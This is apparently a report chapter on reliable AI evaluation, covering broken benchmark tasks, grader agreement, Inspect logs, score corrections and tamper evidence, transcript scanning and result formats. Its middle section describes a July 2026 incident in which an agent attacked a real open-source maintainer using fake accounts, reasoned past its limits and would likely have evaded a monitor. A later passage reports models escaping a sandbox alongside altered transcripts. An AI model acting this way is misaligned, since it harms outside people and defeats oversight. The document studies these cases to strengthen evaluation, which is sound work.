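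Engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. The agents may have missed some of these because a weak test produces a pass, which looks less suspicious than a failure.

Running the reference solutions would have missed most of these faults. The tests came from the same code changes as the reference solutions, so an overly strict test will usually accept its own reference solution. A second expert who solved the task from the instructions alone would be much more likely to expose the problem.

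Models must have passed some of the broken tasks, because the best model scored 80.3%, and no model could have scored above 70% if 30% of the tasks had been impossible. The tests may have been weak, or the models may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the original fix. Removing the broken tasks could raise or lower a model's score.

The estimate of 30% could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. It could also be too high, because the engineers reviewed only suspicious tasks and may have come to expect faults. Mixing in a random sample of unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which they were, would have addressed both problems. OpenAI develops models that compete on this benchmark, so an independent repeat of the audit would be valuable.

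### Agreement between graders and frozen rubrics

When experts grade open-ended answers, a simple percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two biologists each pass 80 of 100 answers and agree on 84. Someone who passed every answer without reading it would agree with either biologist 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

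Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the two biologists, p_e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0, which the careless grader would get, means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The experts should grade separately before they confer, as OpenAI's engineers did. They can then discuss their disagreements to find out whether one of them made a mistake or the rubric is ambiguous. If they revise the rubric, they need to measure agreement again on new answers, because they already know what they decided about the old ones. The team should also keep the original grades, because the agreed grades don't show how often the experts first disagreed.

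Low agreement between experts also limits how well a team can check a model grader. Inspect Evals suggests starting with 50 to 100 expert grades and using them to convert the model's scores to the experts' scale. If the model agrees with an expert on 84% of 50 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is about 74% to 94%, so the team may need more grades before relying on the model for a close comparison.

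Ordinary error bars on an evaluation score don't account for grading errors. If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, true scores of 60% and 80% will be measured as about 56% and 73%. Running more attempts would narrow the error bars but wouldn't correct this bias.

Teams should also freeze the rubric under a commit hash before they see the results. Otherwise they may look for grading mistakes only when a score surprises them, which would bias the comparison between models even if each correction were right. UK AISI settles its scoring rules before it gets access to a model. It leaves the final prompts and settings open because staff need to adapt them to the model, and it tunes them on tasks that are not in the test.

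If transcripts reveal that a frozen rubric wrongly rejects "1.5 hours", the team should correct the rubric, log the change, regrade every model's saved answers and publish both the old and new scores. Graders should not know which model wrote each answer.

### Lessons from maintaining Inspect Evals

A public collection has to keep hundreds of items working as models and software change, which is harder than reviewing one item. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire explained that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without peer review. The shared collection was meant to solve both problems. UK AISI built it with Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research organisation.

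Volunteers converted many of the benchmarks in five-week programmes, with one project manager for five to ten engineers. The volunteers worked in pairs to check each other's code. Abbas and colleagues required results within 5% of the published ones, and found that mismatches were fairly common because benchmark authors often left out settings such as the temperature. To save money, volunteers often tested only 10% to 20% of a dataset or spent at most $100. Small samples make the 5% rule unreliable. If a model's true score is 50% and the sample has 100 items, a correct conversion will give a score more than five percentage points away from 50% about 27% of the time.

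Users did not fully trust these checks. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact's funding proposal, *inspect evals*, summarised feedback from eight staff at UK AISI and its US counterpart. They reported crashes, badly configured tools and undetected cheating by models. Users therefore repeated the quality checks themselves, although the project was meant to end such duplication. The maintainers had asked for funding for three full-time staff and received enough for 1.2. Applicants for funding have reason to emphasise such problems, but the maintainers' later decisions are consistent with the proposal's account.

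By 2026 Inspect Evals had more than 120 evaluations in one software package. Pinning every library's version would have kept results stable, but different evaluations needed conflicting versions. Thorough review improved quality, but it discouraged contributors and took more time than the maintainers had. On 8 May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting code for new evaluations, according to *About the Register*. Contributors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that adds it to a public register. Each evaluation installs separately, so an update to one can't break another.

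The register has minimal entry requirements, such as pinned external files, and most quality checks inform users without blocking a listing. A listed evaluation is easy to find, but an expert may not have reviewed it. Anyone basing a safety decision on one should still run its reference solutions, read some transcripts and ask a domain expert to attempt a few items.

UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), the documentation for the September release, also allows only approved contributors to change the code of the older evaluations. Other users can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it, so the maintainers can see what went wrong without first reproducing the run.

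## Logs, corrected scores and audit trails

Anyone checking a published score usually has to rely on the log, just as the maintainers of Inspect Evals rely on the logs that users upload with bug reports. Inspect's log format includes most of the information an outsider needs, and the team that ran the evaluation has to supply the rest.

### What a log has to contain

UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields in the format.

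| To reconstruct | Inspect's log contains | The team has to save separately |
|---|---|---|
| Task code | Repository, commit, and a flag for uncommitted changes | The uncommitted changes |
| Items | Dataset location, item identifiers, each item's input and target | The contents of files copied into the sandbox |
| Settings | Model, scaffold, arguments (including defaults), limits, package versions | The container image |
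| Model calls | Provider's request and response identifiers, any switch to a fallback model | Most raw requests, unless the user turns on full logging |
| Attempts | Messages, tool calls, errors, token use, the limit that ended the attempt | The final files in the sandbox |
| Scores | Every score and its edit history, counts of scored and unscored attempts | The code of a custom scorer, if it is not in the commit |

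The flag for uncommitted changes is easy to overlook. If a researcher loosens a scorer, runs the evaluation and never commits the edit, the log records a commit that contains the old scorer. The flag shows that something differed from that commit, but the log does not contain the edit, so nobody else can repeat the scoring. The flag can also be a false alarm, because a stray file of notes in the same folder sets it too. The simplest policy is to start official runs only from a clean copy of the repository.

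Inspect also lets an operator adjust some limits during a run. The log keeps the starting values and lists each change with its time and author. Someone who copies only the starting values may therefore rerun the later items under the wrong limits.

A team can use a provider's request identifier to ask the provider about that request, for example if the team suspects that a faulty server handled it. Inspect logs an identifier and a status code for every request, including retries, to OpenAI, Anthropic and several other providers. It can't do this in batch mode, where the provider processes many requests together.

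A log with the status "success" may be missing some attempts. After a crash, an operator can recover the log and mark the unfinished attempts as terminated, and Inspect can then label the recovered log a success. An operator can also end a run early, leaving some items in the queue. Readers should therefore compare the planned number of attempts with the numbers completed and scored.

Complete logs of agent runs take up a lot of space because an agent resends its history with every model call. If each of 100 steps adds one message, a log that stores every call in full contains 5,050 messages. Newer versions of Inspect store each message once and compress the file better. UK AISI reports that these changes make logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller, with larger reductions for longer tasks.

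### Correcting a score

Suppose a team runs a 100-item evaluation with one attempt per item. The log lists 52 items as solved, 38 as failed and ten as infrastructure errors. A biologist reading the transcripts finds two correct answers that the grader rejected because they were in hours instead of minutes, as in the yeast example.

The biologist can correct these scores with Inspect's `edit_score()` function, which takes the new value, an explanation, the editor's name and a reason. Inspect adds the time and appends the new value to the score's history, which still begins with the original. It also adds an event to the record of the attempt, so the edit appears in the log viewer. It then recomputes the totals, and the number of solved items rises from 52 to 54.

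The correction exists only in the computer's memory until the biologist saves the log. By default, saving overwrites the original file, so it is better to save the corrected log as a new file and keep the original for comparison.

Manual edits suit isolated mistakes. The error with hours could have affected any attempt, so the team should also fix the grader and rescore all saved answers.

Sometimes the attempt itself is flawed, for example because the agent found the answer key in a leftover file. Changing its score to a failure would mean guessing that the agent couldn't have succeeded without the key. Inspect lets the reviewer mark the attempt as invalid and record who did so and why. Inspect then also marks the log as containing invalid attempts. If the run belongs to an evaluation set, Inspect retries it the next time someone executes the set.

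### Why an edit history is not proof

The history is complete only if everyone makes changes through Inspect's editing functions. A log is an ordinary file, and anyone with permission to change it could replace a score and delete the history. Inspect also accepts whatever name the editor enters. In its advice on logs from other people, UK AISI warns that "whoever wrote a log controls every field in it".

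Four additional measures make tampering easier to detect.

| Measure | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Storage versions | The file store keeps the old copy when someone overwrites a log | An administrator may be able to delete old copies |
| Hash | Anyone can check whether a file has changed since someone computed its hash | A forger who can replace the hash as well can hide the change |
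| Digital signature | The holder of a particular secret key approved this exact file | The signer may have approved false contents |
| Separate access record | A list of who read, changed or deleted the file, and when | It does not cover copies outside the file store |

In the example, the team could hash the log file when the run ends and publish the hash or send it to someone outside the team. After the correction, the team would publish a second hash and keep both files. An outsider could then confirm that the first file predates the correction and compare the two files to check that only two scores and the totals had changed.

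On Amazon's file storage, Inspect can also reject an edit if someone else has changed the log in the meantime. This prevents two reviewers from accidentally erasing each other's corrections, but a forger could write to the file without using this check.

These measures protect a log only after it exists. They can't show whether a team invented the transcripts, or ran the evaluation five times and published only the best run. Records held by other parties can help. A provider that has kept records can confirm whether the requests in a log took place, and the records of a gateway such as Middleman would contain evidence of the four unpublished runs.

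### The danger of running a stranger's log

Retrying an evaluation from its log runs the task file, scaffold and scorers named in the log. For some tasks hosted on Hugging Face, Inspect takes the dataset and the scaffold and scorer options from a settings file in an online repository. An attacker could use this to write a log that, when retried, runs a program on the reader's computer, which might steal provider keys or alter other logs. A retry also uses the model address in the log, so it could send private test items to a server the attacker controls.

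Rescoring a log carries a similar risk, which is unfortunate because rescoring is the cheapest way to check a result. Reading a log, editing its scores and recomputing its totals are safer because, during these operations, Inspect does not load the task file named in the log and rejects metric options that would start a model. Users can turn off this protection with the `trust_log` setting, which they should use only for logs from people they trust.

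A cautious checker can begin by recomputing the totals from the stored scores. To check the scores themselves, the checker should first read the scoring code, then run it in an isolated container with no access to other work. If the scorer calls a model, a temporary key with a low spending limit reduces the possible damage.

### Counting infrastructure errors

After the correction, the example has 54 solved items, 36 failures and ten infrastructure errors. The score is 54% if the team counts the errors as failures and 60% (54 out of 90) if it drops them.

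The first figure is the success rate of the model and the computing setup together, while the second estimates the model's success rate on a working setup. If the ten attempts had run properly, the score would have been between 54% (all ten failed) and 64% (all ten solved).

Dropping items that ended in errors is fair when the errors are unrelated to the items and to the agent's behaviour, such as when one machine loses power. The model would then probably have solved about six of the ten lost items, which gives a score of 60%.

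The errors are often not random. If all ten occurred on long items, and the model solves only 30% of such items, it would have solved about three of them and scored 57%, so dropping the errors would overstate its score by three points. Dropping errors can also understate the score if the agent's most successful method needs the most memory. If nine of the ten attempts would have succeeded, the score would have been 63%. In Anthropic's resource experiment, most crashed attempts had not been heading for a correct solution, so dropping them would have made the model look better than it was.

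The choice can change the order of two models when one has more errors than the other.

| Model | Solved | Failed | Errors | Errors as failures (%) | Errors dropped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 36 | 10 | 54.0 | 60.0 |
| B | 57 | 42 | 1 | 57.0 | 57.6 |

It can also be hard to tell whether the infrastructure or the agent caused an error. An agent that starts a hundred programs at once may crash its own sandbox, and a team could reasonably count that as the agent's failure. The team should write its rule for such cases before it sees the scores and apply it to every model.

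By default, Inspect stops the run at the first error. Users can instead allow a certain number or share of errors, retry the affected items, or score attempts that ended in an error. Retrying is usually best once the fault is gone, but if heavy methods caused the crashes, the surviving attempts will tend to be those that used lighter ones. The log lists the errors that led to retries, so readers can see how often retries happened. Whatever rule a team chooses, it should publish all three counts so that readers can calculate the score under either rule.

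### How 50 software projects report failures

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 widely used repositories for training or evaluating models, examining the code at a pinned commit to see what happens when a model call, a grader or an environment fails. None of the 50 reports the number of failed, crashed or missing attempts alongside the headline score.

| What the software does with failures | Audit entries |
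|---|---|
| Includes them in the score without saying so | 11 |
| Drops them without a visible count | 31 |
| Logs them, but not beside the score | 9 |

The entries add up to 51 because one repository handles failures in two ways. The most common practice, dropping failures without a count, also leaves readers least able to correct for bias. In the example, they would see 60% and could not tell that ten attempts were lost.

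Masters and colleagues also list 37 pairs of conventions that lead to different success rates, costs or running times. Some of these comparisons do not fit the paper's description, which is that reporting rules can change a result "for fixed evidence". The largest difference in success rate, 24.6 points, is between the best and worst prompt templates on MMLU, where the evidence was not fixed because a different prompt can change the model's answers.

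A second experiment is more convincing because it changed only the scoring rule and kept the saved outputs the same. The largest change was 20.9 points, on MLE-bench, where the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places when the grader changed.

The paper proposes that researchers publish a "rollout card" with their results. A rollout is one attempt by an agent, and the card is a package with four parts:

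- the full record of each attempt, including crashes and cancellations
- the rules that turned those records into scores, with their versions
- a "drops manifest", which lists the data that each rule used, filtered out or ignored
- any limits on access, such as redactions or licences

In the example, the drops manifest would list the ten excluded attempts and the rule that excluded them. The card could also mark parts of the record as redacted or available only on request, which matters for evaluations with dangerous content.

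Researchers can also use saved records to answer questions that the original researchers did not ask. Masters and colleagues reanalysed public data from GAP, a study of whether agents use tools safely. Of the responses that GAP had certified as safe, 20.6% came with a forbidden tool call. The team has an interest in promoting its format, which it built into its own software, ERGON. But the main benefit comes from publishing the records and scoring rules, and an Inspect log with a short list of exclusions would provide much of it.

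### Reviewing transcripts at scale

People can't read every transcript in a large collection. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, after an incident in July 2026, UK AISI scanned around 40,000 old evaluation transcripts, containing almost four million messages, for similar behaviour. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need about 3,300 hours to read them all.

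Inspect Scout, an open-source tool, automates much of this work and reads Inspect logs directly. UK AISI (2026) published a step-by-step procedure for it in February. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, has a similar purpose. With such tools, a researcher describes what to look for, such as an agent searching for the answer key, and a language model checks each transcript for it. People then read the flagged transcripts and decide whether each flag is correct.

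A scan can miss incidents if the relevant transcripts are left out of it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. An automated agent that helped select the transcripts had missed some, which Anthropic discovered while gathering transcripts for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident.

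The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

Finding known cases again is a useful test of a scan, but four cases are too few to show that it misses few incidents. A scan that detects only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also happened in evaluations from the same outside partner, so finding them is only weak evidence that the scan would detect other kinds of incident.

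People need to check both the transcripts that the reviewing model flags and those it doesn't. Suppose 20 of 40,000 transcripts contain serious misconduct. A model that detects 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 19 real cases and about 400 false ones. Reading the flagged transcripts would expose the false alarms but not the missed case. If people also read 300 random unflagged transcripts and found no misconduct, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs in less than about 1% of unflagged transcripts, which could still mean almost 400 missed cases.

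For rare behaviour, it is more efficient to add transcripts with known misconduct and count how many the reviewing model finds. Real misconduct may be harder to recognise than the added examples, so the test set should include real cases where possible. The team should repeat these checks when it changes the reviewing model or its instructions, as it would for any other model grader.

### The July 2026 incident and its replay

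Investigators learned a lot from the saved records of the incident that led to UK AISI's scan. The institute ran one capture-the-flag challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet that had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code.

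The transcript showed what the model did and that it mistakenly described the maintainer as a "persona" in the exercise, but not whether this mistake caused the attack. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident for UK AISI with changed information (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

The researchers started from a summary made just before the model submitted its code. A harness writes such a summary when an agent's history becomes too long. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the results of its tool calls without internet access, so nothing the tested model did could affect anyone. In separate copies, they asked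 the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 for each model.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but with 16 clarifications it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%). A mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore does not fully explain the behaviour.

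Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a settings file for Anthropic's coding tool, although many real programmers have such files. The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument, which Mythos 5 used more often than any other model they tested. Every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They describe their evidence about the underlying cause as indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

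Some of the results depend on definitions and question wording. A run counted as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action, so the 25 out of 25 may include runs without a completed attack. Six of seven models often attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm a real person. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

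The records also contained misleading text. Depending on the model, 15% to 45% of transcripts with summarised reasoning included a refusal to continue. The researchers believe these refusals came from a separate model that summarises the agent's reasoning. A reviewer who attributed them to the agent would think it had refused and then attacked anyway. The researchers used the original reasoning when they analysed how the models reasoned. Logs should therefore record whether they contain the original reasoning or a summary.

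Even original reasoning can mislead a reviewer. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring model would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the agent's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. One of the replay's checks avoided this problem because Opus 5 saw only the tool calls and their results when it judged whether they suggested any link between the maintainer and the test. It found evidence against a link in 18 of 25 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. New information therefore does not explain why, as its attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated.

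In this study, Opus 5 simulated the environment, classified all the outputs, and was also one of the models under test. The study lists several limitations, but not classification errors. Agreement rates with human reviewers would make the percentages easier to trust.

The team also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 attempts reached the history length limit before the scenario ended. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of attempts that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real environment. Three newer Claude models attacked in at most 1% of attempts, but they were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend).

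Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day in October as UK AISI's findings. It covers the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions. Anthropic examined the most serious transcript in depth and the other eight separately. It notes that the cybersecurity safeguards used on its general-release models were off during the test. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty by the model.

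The agreement between the two investigations is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the teams used the same transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the teams disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. UK AISI's replay can't settle this, since it measured both changes in the same models.

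Only a few researchers at the two organisations could read the unredacted transcripts, which UK AISI is also sharing with METR for a separate review. UK AISI has published the system prompt and a redacted version of the summary with every edit marked. Outsiders can use these to build a similar test, but can't repeat the original replay or check its quotations against the full transcript.

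## Publishing results in a common format

A published log lets outsiders check one run, but comparing results from many teams is harder because harnesses, leaderboards and papers report them differently. Batzner and colleagues found 31 formats when they collected public results for Every Eval Ever, a standard file format and public database. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* traces the project to a 2024 workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The project followed the example of Croissant, a standard for describing datasets. It launched in February 2026. By 4 May the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, and a paper followed in June.

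### What one record contains

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) reproduces the database's record of a GPQA-Diamond test that Writer, an AI software company, ran on Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

| Part of the record | What it describes | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, with what software | Writer, an independent party, with version 0.3.0 of its harness, wasp |
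| Model and access route | Which model, and how the evaluator reached it | `moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking`, served with SGLang |
| Generation settings | How the model produced its answers | Optional fields for temperature, output limit, prompt template and so on |
| Metric and score | What the number means | Accuracy, from 0 to 1, higher is better: 0.8434 |
| Item-level data | What happened on each question | An optional second file |

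The score equals 167 correct answers out of 198. The record gives no standard error, but it would be about 2.6 percentage points if the model answered each question once. The record shows that Writer used a copy of the questions from another Hugging Face account, not the benchmark authors' own. It doesn't give the copy's revision hash, so a second team could download different data under the same name. Writer ran the test on 18 April 2026, and the record dates from 29 April. The format stores these dates separately because people often add results long after a run.

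The metric fields prevent the common mistake of comparing scores that share a name but were calculated differently. For example, perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Papers often use the name for both per-token and per-word scores. Batzner and colleagues calculated both for Llama-2-7B from the same underlying measurements and got 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word.

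The item-level file has one line per item, with the prompt, reference answer, output, score and any error. For agents, it contains the whole sequence of messages and tool calls. Each line can also have a hash of the prompt and reference answer, so two teams can match identical items even if they use different identifiers for them.

### Partial, duplicate and corrected records

Only a few fields are mandatory, such as the source, the model and the score. A stricter standard would have excluded most existing results, but under this one many records lack important settings. Averaged equally across the 31 formats, 27% of records name the platform that served the model and 23% give the temperature. Across all records, only about 2% name the platform. About 71% of the records come from alphaXiv, a website for research preprints, and papers often leave out such details.

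Each run gets its own random identifier, so a repeated run does not replace an earlier one. The designers decided against computing an identifier from the settings, because no fixed list of settings fully defines a run. In the *Review summary*, the EvalEval Coalition's collection of comments on its format, one contributor notes that a result submitted twice would have two different creation times. The database's automatic check warns about likely duplicates but accepts them. Anyone who averages the records therefore has to remove duplicates first, or one run could count several times.

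Accepted records are never edited, since changing a score would invalidate any analysis that had used it. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record and links the old one to it. A faulty result can also be marked as retracted, with a reason. If developers complained that a leaderboard had tested their agent with an outdated harness, the maintainers would keep the result, mark it as disputed and invite a new one. These rules were still a proposal when the paper appeared, because nobody had yet disputed a record.

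Most teams will create records with a converter, and converters exist for HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness. Their output sometimes relies on assumptions. For example, if an item in an EleutherAI log has no numeric score, the converter enters a zero and marks the answer wrong. A grading failure could then look like a failure by the model, so teams should compare the converted totals with the original log before publishing.

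### A rerun of three models on HELM

Batzner and colleagues tested the format by rerunning three open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks. They converted HELM's published results and their own to the common format, matched items by hash and counted how often the scores were equal. Matching by hash worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

All three failures involved Entity-Matching, the product-listings test in which a pandas update had changed the row order. The hashes showed that the two sides shared no items. To find out why, the team ran HELM with old and new versions of its data libraries. HELM selected the official items with the old versions and the team's items with the new ones.

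On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, 92.0% to 92.7% of scores agreed. Some disagreement was inevitable because HELM runs this test at a temperature of 1. If a model has probability p of succeeding on an item, two independent runs agree when both succeed or both fail, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over all items, this gives

expected agreement = p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2 Var(p)

where p̄ is the average success rate and Var(p) is its variance between items. A model with a 4% chance of success on every item would agree with itself 92% of the time, so high agreement is easy to reach on a test that a model mostly fails. The two sides also differed slightly in what they measured. HELM's published files contain one answer per item and the local files contain five, although the recipe specified five for both.

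The largest disagreement came from Pythia on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, a test of logical reasoning. The official answers were empty and scored zero, while the local ones contained text and sometimes scored points. The difference was visible in the records, but the explanation was in HELM's lower-level files. Pythia's official answers had all begun with a line break, which HELM treated as a signal to stop, discarding the text that followed. The official run used the hosting company Together AI, and the local run used Hugging Face's software.

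Smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and the team could not tell whether they came from the weights, numerical precision, tokenizer or serving software. The format can show that two runs used different items or produced different outputs, but it can't recover details that nobody recorded. The rerun covered only small models from 2023 answering single prompts, so it did not test whether the format would help diagnose a faulty scaffold or container.

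### An audit of about 102,000 results

Reuel and colleagues combined records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models, then checked what was missing. Their audit covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and its main percentages have different denominators.

| Finding | Share | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic reproducibility field is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
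| Only one party reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Parties differed by more than the threshold on some metric | 7.2% | About 900 pairs with several reporters |
| Organisations differed by more than the threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores on the same metric from several organisations |

The basic fields are temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. Agent results also need a description of the evaluation plan and its limits, but none of them included one. These are minimal requirements, since the audit did not require a random seed or hardware details. However, an empty temperature field is not always an omission, because Anthropic's newer models reject non-default values.

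The database may also lack a field that the original publication contains. A program that copies scores from a leaderboard will miss a temperature setting given in a paper's appendix. For 180 pairs that both the developer and an independent evaluator had reported, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic fields, while the independent evaluators' records contained 16.6%. Developers may disclose less, but a figure of 0.0% suggests that the collection process also lost information.

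The same problem affects the audit's figure for documentation. The median benchmark had three of the 28 recommended fields (10.7%). But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a system that writes them automatically. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with such a description had 93% of the recommended information, and the others had 11%. The median is therefore low mainly because the system had produced so few descriptions.

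The last two rows of the table describe much the same disagreements. Of the 181 groups, 94 (51.9%) exceeded the threshold, affecting about 65 pairs. Most of the 900 pairs apparently had no two scores that the audit could compare, so 51.9% is a better guide to how often comparable scores disagree. But that rate may not apply to the 98.2% of pairs with a single reporter, because models and benchmarks that attract several evaluators are unlikely to be typical.

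The threshold is 5% of the metric's range, or five points for a percentage score, regardless of the number of items. In the earlier example with 200 items and one attempt at each, about 8% of repeat runs would differ by more than five points by chance alone. Random variation therefore probably explains only a small part of the 51.9%.

More of the disagreements could come from treating different models or benchmarks as the same one. The audit used software to recognise different names for the same model or benchmark, and in samples of 200 it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. One of the reported disagreements is between scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

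The database also contains only what volunteers submitted and what converters could read, so it is not a random sample of published results. It overrepresents English-language benchmarks and large frontier models. The percentages therefore describe this collection and are not estimates for all AI evaluations.

### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) avoided some of these problems by having a person read the papers and their code repositories. That person scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five areas: the benchmark's identity, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The average score was 0.38 for the eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the four that introduced older tests such as MMLU.

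None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models or gave a container image's digest. Cost can change which setup looks best. In Every Eval Ever's records for CocoaBench, an agent benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with each of two scaffolds, but one run cost $111 and the other $166.

The agent papers' lower average comes from areas other than the harness category, which applies only to agents. The gap is especially due to cost and benchmark identity. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness category lowered the average, but by their own scores the average would be slightly lower without it, at 0.36. The audit is only a pilot, since one person scored each paper once and some scores were close calls. It covers the papers that introduced benchmarks, not the many later papers that report results on them.

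Eleven of the twelve papers disclosed at least some model settings, while temperature was missing from 93.9% of the combinations in Reuel and colleagues' audit. The two audits examined different kinds of publication, but the contrast supports the idea that some settings are reported in papers but never reach the database. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They recommend that harnesses automatically write the missing details to a file, which would help with both the omissions in papers and the gaps in the database.

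### The case for releasing every answer

Even a fully documented average score hides faults in individual test items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. The paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items, to show what such data can reveal.

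One example is a set of about 1,000 simple deduction problems from bAbI, an older reasoning benchmark. A typical problem states which animals fear which others and asks what Emily the wolf is afraid of. The researchers grouped problems on which models tended to succeed or fail together, and the groups largely matched the correct answers. One group contained the problems with the answer "sheep", another mostly those with "wolf", and the third those with "mouse" or "cat". A model's score therefore depended partly on which animals it tended to name.

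The team also calculated each item's discrimination, which is the correlation between models' scores on that item and their scores on the rest of the test. Good items have a clearly positive correlation. A value near zero or below means that strong models do no better than weak ones, which can happen when the answer key is wrong. Some MMLU-Pro items had poor discrimination even though experts had reviewed them. The statistic can't prove that an item is faulty, but reviewers can use it to decide which items to check first, which takes far less work than rereading everything.

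### Contaminated tests

The main objection to publishing test items and answers is that they can end up in training data. The OpenEval paper responds that developers can filter out test items more easily when the items are public. But developers have to choose to filter, and filters can miss reworded copies. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level on the test.

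Secrecy offers less protection than it seems to, however. Angulo and colleagues describe five ways in which a model can get information that inflates its score or changes what the test measures:

- The training data contain the test item itself.
- The training data contain the source of the item, such as a published medical case report.
- The item asks for a prediction, but the event happened before the model's training ended.
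- The item is new, but the training data contain many others with the same structure.
- The agent finds the answer during the test, for example online.

Keeping the test private closes only the first route fully. Publishing the test reopens that route and also makes the answers easier to find online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that leaked answers on the web accounted for part of research agents' high scores. It recommends strictly controlling access to benchmarks and banning redistribution of their items, but also publishing agents' search queries and the pages they retrieved, so that readers can see whether an agent looked up the answer.

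Whether an agent finds an answer during a test depends on the run, so a benchmark's authors can't certify in advance that it won't happen. Angulo and colleagues therefore want each score to carry its own contamination statement, which may be "unknown". None of the 41 documents in their audit addressed all five contamination routes. Their two coders often disagreed (median weighted kappa 0.21), so the audit's more detailed percentages are uncertain. Reuel and colleagues list structured contamination information as the most important addition to their own system.

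Transcripts usually show a lookup, but not always. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into other organisations' systems. Independent investigators found altered transcripts. Evaluators running tests like that also need records that the agent can't reach.

The risk of contamination is a weak reason to withhold responses to tests that are already public, such as MMLU. It is a much stronger reason for private tests, because one release could spoil items that took experts months to write.

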